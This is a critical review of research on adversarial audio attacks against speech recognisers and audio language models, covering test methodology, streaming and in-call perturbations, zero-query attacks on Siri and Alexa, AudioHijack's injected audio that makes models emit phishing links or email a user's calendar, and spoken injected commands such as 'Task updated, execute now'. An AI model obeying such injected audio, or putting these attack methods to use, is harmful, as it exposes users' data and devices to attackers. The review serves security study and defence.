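A standard deviation of 8 points is plausible for long, clear messages. The confidence interval that Mansoor and colleagues give for Whisper in a quiet room implies about 6.5 points for messages of roughly 100 words from one reader. Short commands vary much more, since one mistake in five words is a 20% error rate. Results from some services also vary widely in difficult conditions. Zoom's interval for 16 whispered messages runs from 19% to 60%, which implies a standard deviation of around 40 points. With that much variation, detecting an 8-point rise would take almost 400 trials per group.

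The attack itself can increase the variation between trials by ruining the transcripts of some utterances and leaving others untouched. If the standard deviation is 8 points without the attack and 24 with it, detecting even the 8-point rise takes 79 trials per group instead of 16.

In a small test with 16 trials per group and a standard deviation of 8 points, a tester would miss a real 3-point rise about four times in five. When the result did pass the 5% significance threshold, the measured rise would have to be at least 5.5 points, almost double the true one. Small live studies that report a significant effect are therefore likely to exaggerate it, especially if similar studies that find no effect go unpublished.

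### A recorded talker

The simplest way to get the missing comparison is to replace the person with a recording played through one loudspeaker and play the attack through another. The live software still runs as it would in a call, but the tester can repeat the same speech with and without the attack.

Using recordings also saves a lot of work, because the tester can make paired comparisons. If the paired error rates have a standard deviation of 8 points and a correlation of 0.75, about 28 recordings are enough to detect a 3-point rise. Each recording is played twice, for a total of 56 plays, compared with 224 separate live utterances without pairing.

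A recording played through a loudspeaker can't react as a live speaker would, by getting louder or hesitating, and it can't move around the room. A loudspeaker also sends sound into the room differently from a mouth, and playback adds errors of its own, so the clean error rate may be too high. The test therefore measures how the attack affects the transcription software, but not how it would affect a conversation.

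### Random alternation

Testers who need real speakers can group the utterances in pairs and play the attack during one utterance in each pair, chosen at random. Updates, tiredness and a worsening connection then affect the trials with and without the attack about equally. Li and Ray similarly sent versions with and without silence back to back in random order.

The tester should also assign the sentences at random, or the fan problem returns. Even with alternation, each utterance has no comparison of its own, so the test needs the large numbers in the table above. Alternation also makes carry-over more likely, because attacked and clean trials follow each other closely. Longer pauses reduce carry-over, but they lengthen the session and hide any effect that builds up during continuous noise.

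### Saving the sound

A tester who saves the microphone's audio can transcribe it repeatedly, to separate the recogniser's random variation from differences between utterances, and can also test it on other models. Ideally, the tester saves one copy before the device processes the audio and another afterwards, to see where an attack disappeared. Some services help with the second copy. OpenAI, for example, lets developers retrieve a user's audio after noise cancellation and speech detection.

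A later transcription of the same audio may not match the live one. Li and Ray compared the live and file versions of three services and found that the transcripts differed for 35% of utterances with Google, 47% with OpenAI and 70% with Azure. The live version's rate of serious errors was higher for Google and Azure and lower for OpenAI, with differences of two to four percentage points. A rerun should therefore use the live interface and send the audio in the original chunks at the speed of speech, as Mansoor and colleagues did with their clips.

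A tester also can't tell from a saved recording how the speech would have been transcribed without the attack, because the two are already mixed. A second microphone close to the speaker's mouth provides a rough substitute for a clean recording, since it picks up much more of the voice than of the attack. But close speech is easier to transcribe than distant speech, so comparing the two recordings would overstate the attack's effect unless the tester measures the same difference in trials without the attack and subtracts it.

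### Complete logs and fixed versions

If testers log every provisional transcript with the time it appeared, others can check whether the attack caused a lasting error or one that soon disappeared. But a full log contains many results that a tester could choose to report, so it only helps if the tester has named the main one in advance.

Fixing the software version removes the risk of an update partway through testing. This is easy with an open model on the tester's own computer and possible with some commercial services, which offer dated versions. The result then applies to that version, which users may have stopped using by the time the paper appears. When a service offers no fixed version, the tester can play the same few clean recordings at the start and end of each session. A sudden change in their transcripts suggests an update, although the tester would need many recordings to detect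 one if the service already varies by 45% between identical requests.

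## Attacks tested on live speech and calls

A perturbation meant to disturb live speech has to reach the microphone together with the words it targets, so it has to be ready before the person has said them. Chiquier and colleagues found that a standard gradient attack took at least 3.1 seconds to compute for two seconds of speech. At 150 words a minute, the speaker would say almost eight more words in that time.

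### One sound for any speech, or a new one every half second

An attacker can avoid the delay with a universal perturbation, a single sound computed in advance to disturb any speech. To make the correct text as improbable as possible, the program searches for the δ that maximises

average over recordings x of loss(x + δ, spoken text)

The attacker then plays the same few seconds of sound on a loop, whoever is talking, and needs no microphone or computing during the speech. But the sound can exploit only weaknesses that most speech shares. Chiquier and colleagues also argue that a defender could subtract the sound because it never changes. In a room, though, the defender would have to estimate how the echoes had altered it.

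A predictive attack instead makes a new perturbation from what the person has just said. The program trains a neural network, g, to maximise

average over recordings x of loss(x + g(earlier speech), spoken text)

Speech can continue in too many ways for the network to predict the next words, so it outputs the sound that should do the most damage on average across all possible continuations.

In *Push the Limit of Adversarial Example Attack on Speaker Recognition*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (a third team led by a Chen) describe PhyTalker, an attack on speaker recognition that falls between the two. They prepared perturbations for short speech sounds in advance. During the attack, software identifies the latest sound and plays the matching perturbation while the person is still talking. Playing a perturbation slightly late weakens this attack less than it would weaken one on transcription,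 because a voice keeps much the same character from one sound to the next. Success against speaker recognition is therefore weak evidence that an attacker could change particular words.

### Half a second ahead

Neural Voice Camouflage, a predictive attack by Chiquier and colleagues, uses the last two seconds of speech to generate half a second of sound, which is played half a second later. Each piece covers speech from half a second to one second after the input ends, so the first 2.5 seconds of a conversation are not disturbed. The computation takes 14 milliseconds, which leaves most of the half-second delay for recording and playback. The researchers also tried forecasting 0.75 and 1 second ahead, but half a second worked best.

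They trained the network on 100 hours of audiobooks with full access to DeepSpeech's parameters. The perturbation's peak was again limited to 0.8% of the speech's peak. For comparison, they used the standard gradient attack to compute a perturbation from speech that had already been spoken, then added it to the speech that followed. This baseline was too slow for real use, but they ignored its computing time. The table gives word error rates against the spoken words, with all added sounds at the same loudness limit.

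| Added sound | DeepSpeech | DeepSpeech trained to resist attacks | Wav2Vec2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 18.7% | 3.8% |
| White noise | 12.8% | 19.4% | 3.9% |
| Gradient attack on past speech | 20.5% | 22.5% | 44.4% |
| Predictive attack | 80.2% | 52.5% | 28.0% |

On DeepSpeech, the predictive attack produced 3.9 times the error rate of the gradient attack. On Wav2Vec2, the gradient attack produced the higher error rate, but the comparison is uneven because the researchers computed that attack on Wav2Vec2 itself and had trained the predictive network only on DeepSpeech.

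To test how much the attack depends on the speech it was made for, they swapped perturbations between speakers. The error rate on DeepSpeech fell from 80.2% to 35.0%. Of the 69 points that the attack adds to the clean rate, about 24 remain with the wrong speech, as they would with a universal perturbation, and the other 45 depend on matching the perturbation to the speech.

One of the tests also shows how the word error rate can overstate an attack's effect. When the researchers added a language model to DeepSpeech to correct unlikely words, the word error rate under attack rose from 80.2% to 87.6%, while the character error rate fell slightly, from 51.4% to 49.0%. The word error rate rose because the language model split non-existent words into pairs of real ones, and each extra word counted as an error.

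All of these results come from recordings, with the perturbation added on a computer. The researchers also demonstrated the attack in real rooms, using a separate device to record a person speaking in two places while loudspeakers played the attack. They write that the attack "generalizes well to real-world settings", but they show only a few example transcripts and give no error rates.

They also left echoes out of the training, arguing that strong reverberation already breaks good recognisers. If so, the room could have caused some of the errors in the demonstration.

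The attack is also harder in a real room, because the attacker's microphone picks it up along with the speech. In the tests on recordings, the network's input was always clean speech. In a room, after the first half-second, the input also contains the attack sound the network has already produced.

### A language model that guesses the next words

*Hearing the Unspoken*, from June 2026, describes an attack called Semantic Gambit that uses a language model to predict what the speaker will say next. The attacker listens to one to four seconds of undisturbed speech, which a recogniser transcribes. Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, then predicts up to 15 more tokens. A generator network uses the audio, transcript and prediction to generate a three-second perturbation with 1% of the power of the speech it covers.

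At best, the attack raised Wav2Vec2's word error rate to 35.6%, from 2% on clean speech. The attack covered only three seconds of each recording, but the error rate is calculated over every word, which dilutes the effect in long sentences. The median error rate was 93% for sentences of 6 to 15 words and 27% for longer ones.

The 35.6% figure is for a perturbation that starts the instant the attacker stops listening. But the system took 0.66 seconds on average to produce the perturbation, and the language model took up nearly all of that time. The researchers also tested delays of half a second and one second, and only the one-second delay leaves enough time to produce it. The table averages their results over the four listening times.

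| Delay | Semantic Gambit | Same generator without text | Universal perturbation | Rebuilt Neural Voice Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 15.6% | 13.8% | 6.1% |
| 0.5 s | 19.2% | 17.1% | 13.9% | 5.0% |
| 1 s | 17.0% | 14.2% | 12.2% | 6.4% |

At equal delays, the text adds between 2 and 12 points. But the generator without text needs only a few milliseconds of computing, so it could easily meet the half-second delay, at which it reached 17.1%. Semantic Gambit needs the one-second delay, at which it reached 17.0%. On the study's hardware, the time spent guessing the next words therefore cancelled out the benefit of the text. A faster language model could change that.

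Small differences in the table are unreliable, because the researchers trained only one generator for each combination of listening time and delay, and the results vary erratically. After one second of listening, for example, Semantic Gambit did better with a one-second delay (18.9%) than with a half-second delay (16.3%), although the longer delay should make the task harder.

It is also unclear why the text helps. When the researchers replaced the guess with the recogniser's own transcript of the coming speech, the attack became weaker in nine of the twelve combinations. If the benefit came from correct guesses, near-perfect knowledge of the words should have made the attack stronger.

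The paper's claim to triple the effect of the previous best streaming attack is based on comparing the 35.6% with 12.2% for its rebuilt version of Neural Voice Camouflage. That version was a weak baseline. It raised the error rate only from 2.0% to 2.2% in one combination, and the universal perturbation beat it in all twelve combinations. Compared with the universal perturbation, the paper's attack at best doubled the error rate, from 17.4% to 35.6%. The original Neural Voice Camouflage reached 28.0% on a Wav2Vec2 model it wasn't trained on, although it disturbed a much larger part of each recording.

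Semantic Gambit tested its attack only in simulation and left over-the-air playback to future work. The researchers simulated the stream by cutting recordings into a listening period, a delay and a three-second window, and then gave the recogniser the whole altered recording. The attack had almost no effect on a small Whisper model, whose error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4%. Many live transcription tools use Whisper, so this result may matter more in practice than the one on Wav2Vec2.

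### Altering the caller's voice before it is sent

On a call, software can avoid prediction by briefly delaying the voice, altering it and sending only the altered version. AudioShield, the system in *Whispering Under the Eaves*, does this on the caller's device. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses sound into a compact code and then rebuilds it. AudioShield adds a universal perturbation, the same one for any speech, to the code instead of directly to the sound. The call program receives the rebuilt voice through a virtual microphone.

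The researchers trained the perturbation on DeepSpeech 2, a later version of DeepSpeech, with commands such as "open the door" as targets. In the tests, however, any sufficiently wrong transcript counted as a success, with the threshold set at a character error rate of 50%. The researchers gave 2,000 recordings directly to commercial services, and AudioShield succeeded on 78% with Amazon, 80% with iFlytek, 81% with Alibaba and 91% with Google. These figures exclude recordings for which a service returned no text.

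In a real-time test, a Bluetooth loudspeaker played ten recordings to a laptop half a metre away. The laptop altered the sound as it arrived, and the same four services transcribed the result. AudioShield succeeded in 35 of 40 cases (87.5%) and added a 409-millisecond delay, which most people would notice in a conversation.

Playback alone can't explain this result. The researchers played an older universal perturbation through the same equipment, and three of the four services got only 12% to 20% of the characters wrong. With AudioShield, the rates were 68% to 83%.

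The autoencoder is a more serious alternative explanation, because compressing and rebuilding a voice could cause errors without any perturbation. The paper reports no real-time test with the perturbation switched off. It reports that altered speech became unintelligible to people after a second pass through the autoencoder, so the processing can evidently degrade speech.

The researchers then varied the place (a bedroom, a meeting room and outdoors), the receiving device and the "speaker", which could mean a person or a loudspeaker. Two recognisers transcribed ten clips in each of 18 set-ups. AudioShield succeeded in 273 of the 360 cases, or 76%, but the rate for a single set-up and recogniser ranged from 2 in 10 to 10 in 10. A test in only one set-up could therefore have given a success rate well below or above 76%.

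They also sent the altered speech through a Zoom call and recorded it on the receiving laptop. The attack succeeded 80% of the time, so most of the effect survived Zoom's compression and filtering. Thirty-six listeners rated the sound quality at 3.6 out of 5. They weren't asked to write down what they heard, so the rating doesn't show how many words a person on the other end would understand.

### Prepared audio in somebody else's meeting

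*When Evil Calls* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes TAINT, a targeted attack that plays prepared audio into an internet call. (A different team wrote *GhostPrefix*.) The attacker doesn't have to follow anyone's speech, so timing is mostly not a problem. The difficulty is getting a precise phrase through the call software.

The team first tried eight attacks from earlier papers. They connected two laptops by Zoom, passed the audio through the call digitally and sent the recording to a speech-to-text service. Six of the attacks failed on all ten samples. Three of those six, *CommanderSong*, *Metamorph* and Yakura and Sakuma's attack, had previously worked over the air. Zoom may not be the only reason these three failed, because they were designed for recognisers whose parameters the attacker knows.

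One older attack, OCCAM, worked on all ten samples, but at a signal-to-noise ratio of 9.4 decibels, compared with 15.3 in its original tests without a call. That difference means almost four times as much perturbation power relative to the speech. The researchers describe it as a 39% decrease, but a percentage of decibels means little. TAINT also worked on all ten samples, at 16.0 decibels and with 1,500 queries, compared with OCCAM's 30,000.

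To design TAINT, the researchers took apart popular call programs and found that the main obstacles were compression, frequency filtering (including noise suppression) and lost or late packets. TAINT keeps the perturbation out of the filtered frequencies, and its search tolerates random changes between queries. It needs only the recogniser's final transcript. The researchers also modelled bad connections so that an attacker can prepare versions for different network conditions without making a call each time.

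Researchers tested TAINT with Zoom, Microsoft Teams, Skype, Webex and Google Meet. It succeeded almost every time against Google's speech-to-text service, with fewer than 1,500 queries. The average signal-to-noise ratio was 16.7 decibels, so the original sound had about 47 times the power of the perturbation.

These tests sent call audio by two routes. In the over-the-line route, the audio goes straight to a transcription service. In the other, the victim's computer plays the call aloud and a voice assistant in the room picks it up. The second route fails if the victim wears headphones or the assistant is in another room.

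The hardest condition was a Zoom meeting in which someone else was talking. TAINT still succeeded at least once within ten attempts, and Zoom didn't highlight the attacker as the active speaker. But a single attempt may have been fairly unreliable. One success in ten attempts may be enough to trigger a command, but an attacker who wants to change one sentence in a meeting's minutes can't repeat the attempt ten times.

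### Which parts were live

The table separates the live parts of each test from the recorded or simulated ones. PhyTalker isn't included because it doesn't attack transcription.

| Test | Speech | Timing of the attack | Room or line | Transcription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Voice Camouflage, main test | Recorded audiobooks | Simulated half-second forecast | None | Altered recordings |
| Neural Voice Camouflage, room demonstration | A person talking | Attack played during the speech | Two real places | Recorded sound, examples only |
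| Semantic Gambit | Recorded audiobooks | Simulated delays, computing time measured separately | None | Whole altered recordings |
| AudioShield, real-time test | Recordings played aloud | Live, 409 ms delay | Real microphone at 0.5 m | Four commercial services |
| AudioShield, Zoom test | Recordings played aloud | Live | Real microphone and Zoom call | Recorded call audio |
| TAINT, comparison with earlier attacks | Attacker's prepared audio | Prepared in advance | Real Zoom call | Recorded call audio sent to a commercial service |

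None of these tests gives error rates with and without the attack for a person's live speech transcribed in real time. The room demonstration comes closest to testing live speech, but it has no measurements. AudioShield's Zoom test comes closest to testing a live call, but it used a loudspeaker in place of the caller, and the audio was transcribed afterwards.

The studies provide good evidence that a network can compute a useful perturbation fast enough for live speech and, separately, that altered speech can survive a real call program. It is much less certain that a perturbation played into a room can keep up with a live talker, because the strongest figures for that, 80.2% and 35.6%, both come from simulated timing with no loudspeaker. None of these results include partial text or its corrections, so it is also unknown how often such an attack would spoil live captions only briefly.

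### When the attacker is the person speaking

Several of these teams present their work as privacy protection. In Neural Voice Camouflage and AudioShield, the speaker adds the perturbation and an eavesdropper runs the recogniser. *VoiceSecure* describes a microphone module that alters a caller's speech to defeat speech recognition and speaker identification. Mathov, Ben Senior and colleagues (2022), in *Stop bugging me! Evading modern-day wiretapping using adversarial perturbations*, add a universal perturbation to internet calls to stop automated wiretaps from detecting the topic. Their method could succeed even if the wiretap transcribed most words correctly, as long as the topic stayed hidden.

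Protecting a speaker's privacy uses the same technique as an attack, but the results have to meet a different standard. Getting half the characters wrong is enough to ruin a meeting's captions, but it may not protect a caller reading out a bank card number at all, because the digits could be in the correct half. For privacy, which words are transcribed correctly therefore matters more than how many. Chiquier and colleagues found that common words such as "the" and "our" were the hardest to disrupt, which helps because they reveal little.

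Protection also has to work every time, because a caller who repeats a secret three times is exposed if it fails once. In its test on voice assistants, *Whispering Under the Eaves* counted the best of three plays, which suits an attacker with several tries but doesn't measure this kind of protection.

Hiding the sound from people in the room matters less when it is used to protect a private conversation. Everyone in the conversation can agree to put up with a hiss, but an attacker has to avoid suspicion. In *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier attacks on voice systems assumed that users wouldn't notice or interrupt the attack.

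An eavesdropper also has more time than a live captioning service. Wrong captions do their harm during the meeting, but an eavesdropper can keep the recording, remove noise from it, try several recognisers or simply listen to it. In the tests of Neural Voice Camouflage, people who transcribed the disturbed speech made only 4% more errors than with clean speech. People in the conversation can therefore still understand each other, but the method offers almost no protection against a human eavesdropper.

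## Tests on commercial assistants and audio language models

The company behind a voice assistant decides how the device processes sound, when it starts listening and which model answers, and it can change any of this without notice. Researchers attacking such a product therefore control much less than with an open recogniser. Many newer assistants also use audio language models, which respond to audio or act on it, so there may be no transcript to score.

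### What a tester can't see

Most assistants use a small detector to listen for a wake word such as "Alexa", and the rest of the system normally ignores any audio before it. An attacker has to trigger the detector or wait until the user has woken the assistant.

If nothing happens, the tester often can't tell why the attack failed. Noise suppression may have removed the perturbation, the detector may have missed the wake word, or the recogniser may have transcribed the original speech. The assistant may also have transcribed the command correctly but rejected it. Trials are also slow, because someone has to play each sound, check what the device did and reset it.

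An attack on an assistant usually aims to trigger an action, such as sending an email. The tester can check whether the target text appears in the reply, whether the model calls the intended tool (a function such as web search or email) and whether the action succeeds. These checks can give very different success rates. In one test of AudioHijack, an attack described below, the target text appeared in 89% of replies. The full action, reading the user's calendar and emailing it to the attacker, succeeded in only 59% of trials because the model often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

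### Ten commands for Siri and Alexa

TAINT, the attack on internet calls, needed many queries to the target service. In *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe ZQ-Attack, which lets an attacker prepare the sound without querying the target. They computed the attack on four small open recognisers with different designs and hoped it would transfer to the target.

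Such transfer had rarely worked before. ZQ-Attack first mixes a synthetic voice speaking the command into a song, as quietly as possible while all four recognisers still transcribe the command. It then adjusts this quiet speech to make it more effective and harder to notice.

The researchers used ten commands, such as "open the door" and "turn on airplane mode". They sent files to online transcription services and played other examples to voice assistants through a small JBL loudspeaker.

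| | Files | Playback |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Microsoft Azure, Tencent, Alibaba, OpenAI | Siri on an iPhone 13, Alexa on an Echo Dot |
| Successful commands | 10 of 10 on each | 10 of 10 on each |
| Average signal-to-noise ratio | 21.9 dB | 15.8 dB |
| What counts as success | At least one example gives the exact command | At least one of ten examples works, with up to three plays each |

The attacks succeeded every time both on the file and over the air, so the success rates can't show how much playback weakened them. The signal-to-noise ratios suggest some effect, since the played examples had about four times as much perturbation power relative to the music. But the targets also differed, and an assistant that expects short commands may be easier to fool than a general transcription service.

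The counting rule for playback is also generous, because each command had up to 30 chances. If each play independently had a 10% chance of success, a command would still count as successful about 96% of the time. Fang and colleagues also report that 6.6 of the ten examples for each command worked on average, which is more informative but still allows three plays per example. If all examples were equally reliable, that would correspond to a success rate of about 30% per play.

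The loudspeaker was about 10 centimetres from the device in a quiet office. At that distance the direct sound is far stronger than the echoes, so the test shows that the attack works through a loudspeaker and microphone but gives little evidence of whether it withstands room echoes. None of the ten commands includes a wake word, so the assistants were presumably already listening.

Updates can also make attacks hard to compare. KENKU, an earlier attack that Fang and colleagues also tested, worked for eight to ten commands on three of the online services and for none on Alibaba's. They suspect that Alibaba had updated its recogniser. Their own perfect scores likewise apply only to the versions of the services and assistants they tested, and nobody can rerun the test on those versions unless the companies kept them available.

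In a listening test, 38 people heard the altered songs through a laptop and then through headphones. With headphones, they reported background speech in 46% of cases and, after a second listen, recognised 23% of the commands. The attack is quieter than its rivals but far from inaudible, as one might expect from a perturbation that began as speech.

### One altered recording and a hundred unseen requests

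AudioHijack targets people who give an assistant a recording and ask about it, for example to transcribe a meeting or identify a piece of music. The attacker controls the recording but doesn't know what the user will ask. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, presented the attack at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. (This is not the Chen who led the simulated tests on speaker recognition.)

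The program searches for an altered recording x′ that minimises

average over requests r of loss(x′, r, t)

where t is the reply that the attacker wants. This is expectation over transformation again, with users' requests in place of rooms. The target reply can be a false statement or a tool call, which the software around the model then carries out. Another term in the search makes the model give the altered audio more weight when it chooses its words. On one model, sounds fitted to a single request worked for 18% to 65% of other requests, depending on the target behaviour. Sounds fitted to many requests worked for more than 77%.

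To hide the changes, the program convolves each short stretch of the recording with its own optimised artificial echo, about 0.2 seconds long. The result should sound like a recording made in a slightly reverberant room. Chen and colleagues support this with computed quality scores but report no listening test. Their signal-to-noise ratios average 28.6 to 30.1 decibels. These ratios compare the altered recording with a version that already has ordinary echoes added, so they omit part of the difference from the original.

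The main test covered 13 open audio language models and ten target replies. For each combination, the researchers altered a 15-second recording using 100 requests, then tested it with 100 new requests, for 13,000 trials in total. Three other language models judged whether each reply showed the intended behaviour. Average success rates for the five types of behaviour were between 84% and 94%.

For the three models that can use tools, the researchers multiplied three rates: how often the model attempted a call, how often the call had the correct format, and how often it ran with the right name and details. For the failed calendar emails above, the calculation is 0.63 × 0.97 × 0.96 = 0.59. The averages for the five tool tests ranged from 79% to 96%. The paper's headline claim uses this range, which comes from only three of the 13 models.

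The averages across all 13 models also obscure the result for SpeechGPT, which mostly resisted the attack. In the main test, the attack worked on it in only 15% to 42% of trials. SpeechGPT converts sound into a sequence of tokens from a set of just 1,000, and Chen and colleagues think this leaves the attacker too few ways to alter the input. Two similar models with more than 16,000 tokens were much easier to attack.

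"Unseen" in this test refers only to the requests. The altered recording and the model were the same as in the search, and the model received the recording directly as data. The 13,000 trials come from 130 altered recordings, so they are not 13,000 independent tests.

The paper doesn't report how often the models gave the target replies to unaltered recordings. This matters for targets such as "I'm unable to hear or process audio" or "I can't help with that", because a model may reply that way to an awkward request without any attack. It hardly matters for "scientists proved the Earth is flat", which a model would almost never produce by chance. Testing the unaltered recordings would have taken little extra work, since the requests and the judges were already in place.

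### The same recordings on commercial services

The researchers then sent altered recordings through APIs to three commercial models, one hosted by Microsoft and two by Mistral. They had computed the attacks on open models from the same families. For each type of behaviour, they chose 50 examples that had succeeded on the open model.

| Intended behaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
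|---|---|---|---|
| False report that there is no audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refusal of a harmless request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| False statement | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Changed persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Unauthorised tool call | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These rates are lower and more varied than those on the open models, even though the researchers tested only examples that had worked locally. For tool calls, the attack succeeded in about 85% of all trials on the open versions of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral Mini, but in 58% and 65% on the hosted versions.

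The drop could have several causes. The companies may run other versions of the models, and the researchers didn't know how the services present tools to the models. Chance also plays a part. These models choose their words partly at random, so an example that worked once may fail on a second try with the same model. Running the 50 chosen examples again on the open model would have shown how much of the drop was due to chance.

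Voxtral Small is the hardest of the three targets. It shares its audio encoder with the open Voxtral Mini, on which the researchers computed the attack, but has a larger language model. The attack transferred, though only 14% of attempts produced the exact phishing link. An attacker with no related open model would probably do worse, and Chen and colleagues say that transfer between model families remains insufficient.

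Two of the model names end in "latest", and the paper acknowledges that updates may prevent others from reproducing the results.

### What "real-world" means here

Chen and colleagues describe the commercial tests as "real-world studies" in the sense that paying customers use the services tested. They report no tests in which the audio was played aloud in a room. They list as a limitation that they did not evaluate integrated platforms or devices, and they leave phones and smart speakers to future work.

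Some coverage interprets the phrase differently. OECD's *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, states that the researchers demonstrated attacks on smart speakers. Futurism's article opens by describing a background video that takes over a smart speaker or a phone's assistant. Either attack might be possible, but the paper contains no evidence for it. AI-Radar's *Voice AI Systems Under Attack* reports that the team has also injected audio into a live voice chat. The paper doesn't include that demonstration, so its success rate can't be assessed.

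Because the attack disguises its changes as reverberation, the effect of playback is especially hard to predict. A real room would add its own echoes to the ones the attacker tuned. The attack might still work, since its changes already resemble room echoes, or the extra echoes might undo the tuning.

### Uploads, meetings and Microsoft's reply

In a statement quoted by Futurism, Microsoft said the study tested the model through "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself". It added that companies often build models into applications, where developers can add further protection. Mistral did not respond to a request for comment.

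Microsoft's description is accurate. The researchers sent the recordings themselves and defined the four tools: web search, file download, calendar and email. A finished product might ask for permission before sending an email or block downloads from unknown sites, but only if its developer adds these protections, and the study didn't measure how many developers do. Even without them, the model's requests for confirmation can stop many attacks, as the 59% result shows.

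How much the objection matters depends on how the audio arrives. Chen and colleagues describe three situations. In the first, a user uploads a recording, a video or a music clip. A direct test models this well if the application doesn't compress or filter the file on the way. In the second, an automated agent fetches audio from websites or messages. This is similar, and there may be no person involved who could notice something odd.

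The third situation is an online meeting in which one participant plays the altered audio and an assistant listens. The direct test is much weaker evidence here, because call software alters the sound and mixes it with other voices. TAINT survived such software, but it was designed to.

Meetings are also long, and the attack succeeded less often in longer recordings. On Gemma-3n, the smallest model the researchers tested, a 15-second altered segment succeeded 97% of the time in a one-minute recording and 58% of the time in a ten-minute one. Doubling the segment to 30 seconds raised the ten-minute rate to 89%. The researchers' hardware couldn't handle longer recordings, so they didn't test a full hour.

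In one defence experiment, WaveGuard, the detector that compares a model's output before and after it alters the sound, did little better than chance against AudioHijack. The researchers suggest that the alterations failed to remove the perturbation. But the result doesn't establish that the adversarial audio tolerates distortion, because they measured only how well the detector separated adversarial recordings from normal ones. They don't report how often the attack itself worked after each alteration, which a reader would need to predict its success on a call.

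### Adversarial noise from a laptop

Sadasivan and colleagues played their sounds aloud. Besides the attack that spoils transcription, they tested a targeted attack on Qwen2-Audio, using a few seconds of noise computed to make the model output a phrase such as "Hey Qwen" or "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events". The test used no speech. A laptop played the noise, an iPhone 15 recorded it, and the researchers gave the recording to the model as a file.

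As files, the sounds worked every time. After playback, success depended on how the researchers had prepared them.

| Variations used in the search | Success after playback |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Time shifts | 0% |
| Time shifts and added noise | 0% |
| Time shifts and missing frequency bands | 70% |
| All three | 100% |

Removing random frequency bands during the search made the attack work, probably because it kept the attack from depending on any one part of the spectrum, which playback might weaken. Time shifts alone were not enough. The researchers never tested band removal without time shifts, so it is unknown whether that would work.

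The percentages come from ten random seeds, not ten plays, so they are weak evidence of how a second play would turn out. The paper also doesn't give the distance between the laptop and the phone.

The recording was also more fragile than the original file. Changing the sampling rate by 20% in either direction left the original fully effective but stopped the recording every time. The strongest noise reduction lowered the original's success rate to 70% and the recording's to zero. EnCodec, a neural network that compresses audio, stopped the recording at all five settings. Playback had evidently left the attack able to tolerate little further change, so a phone that filtered or compressed the sound before the model received it could well have blocked the attack.

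Sadasivan and colleagues call this a basic test and note that it leaves out real wake-word detection and password checks. A model that outputs the words "Hey Qwen" has not woken an assistant, because on most devices a separate detector would have to respond first. The result shows that an attacker can control what this model writes after playback, but attacking an actual calendar would be harder.

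### Spoken commands over the user's voice

In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a synthetic voice to speak a malicious command while the user was talking, often starting with a phrase such as "Task updated, execute now". (Their team is separate from those behind *GhostPrefix* and TAINT.) The attacker doesn't need the wake word because the user has already woken the assistant.

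They disguised the commands in ten ways. Three use ordinary audible speech that the user may not follow: very fast speech, a dialect or a foreign language. Five distort the voice until it resembles noise or a whisper, and two use very high frequencies or ultrasound. None of the ten requires knowledge of the model.

The main benchmark digitally mixed the commands with users' requests and gave the resulting audio to 11 models. Each model's tool calls in a simulated environment were used to determine whether it had followed the attacker, and another language model helped judge this. The attacks succeeded 49% of the time on average. The success rate was 72% for foreign speech, 56% for dialect, 42% for fast speech and 6% for whispers.

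The ultrasound attack, DolphinAttack, had the highest rate, at 82%. Files at the usual sampling rate can't hold ultrasound, so the benchmark files probably contained the command as a microphone would have recorded it. If so, the 82% measures how models respond to a command that has already been recorded, and leaves out the hardest step, which is getting the command into the microphone by ultrasound.

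The researchers also measured how often each model completed the user's own request when there was no attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest attack success rate, at 27%, but it completed only 42% of ordinary requests. Gemini 3 Pro completed 93% and followed the attacker in 69% of cases. A low attack success rate doesn't by itself show that a model is secure, because a model that often fails to follow instructions will also ignore many malicious ones.

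#### Angle, distance and overlap

In the first physical test, Liu and colleagues kept the loudspeaker half a metre from the device and moved it from the front to the side, repeating each configuration 20 times. The attack's average success rate fell from 69% to 28%. The loudspeaker seems to have played the user's speech and the attack together, so both came from the same direction. In normal use, a person would face the phone while the attack came from elsewhere, which would probably make the attack weaker relative to the user's voice.

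For longer distances, the paper lists one result for foreign speech on each of three models at each of 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres. Ten of the 12 attempts succeeded. One model failed at 3 metres but not at 4 or 5, which looks more like chance than an effect of distance. Liu and colleagues warn against treating these cases as full statistics.

They present overlap as a third physical factor, but they measured it on the mixed files. Across 22,000 runs, the attack's success rate held steady or rose as the attack covered more of the user's speech. The model's success rate on the user's request fell sharply, often to below 20% when the attack covered more than three-quarters of the speech. In a room, the two voices would come from different places and at different volumes, so this pattern still needs a playback test.

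The test closest to everyday use was on a commercial phone with the Doubao assistant. Twenty volunteers asked it to check the weather and plan a route while the researchers played three groups of attacks. Each volunteer completed ten trials per group, for 600 in total, without knowing when an attack would occur. The inaudible attacks made the phone carry out the malicious command in about 60% of trials, and few volunteers noticed them. These attacks required a signal generator, an amplifier and an ultrasonic loudspeaker. In a separate demonstration, the phone texted its live location to the attacker.

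This test combines real people, a room and a finished product, which is rare in this field. However, it covers only one phone model, one fixed request and 20 volunteers.

### Why the two kinds of result don't belong together

Success rates for spoken commands can't be used to estimate success rates for fine perturbations. Models learn to understand speech despite echoes and noise, which helps an attacker who uses a spoken command but not one who uses a fine perturbation.

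The two attacks also exploit different weaknesses. A fine perturbation makes the model respond to words that nobody said, whereas with an audible injected command the model recognizes the words correctly but obeys the wrong person. Better speech recognition could therefore make the second problem worse. In the benchmark, the model that was nearly the best at ordinary requests also followed the most injected commands. Liu and colleagues write that a user's speech often disrupts the precise perturbations of older attacks, while their own commands still worked well when they overlapped with it.

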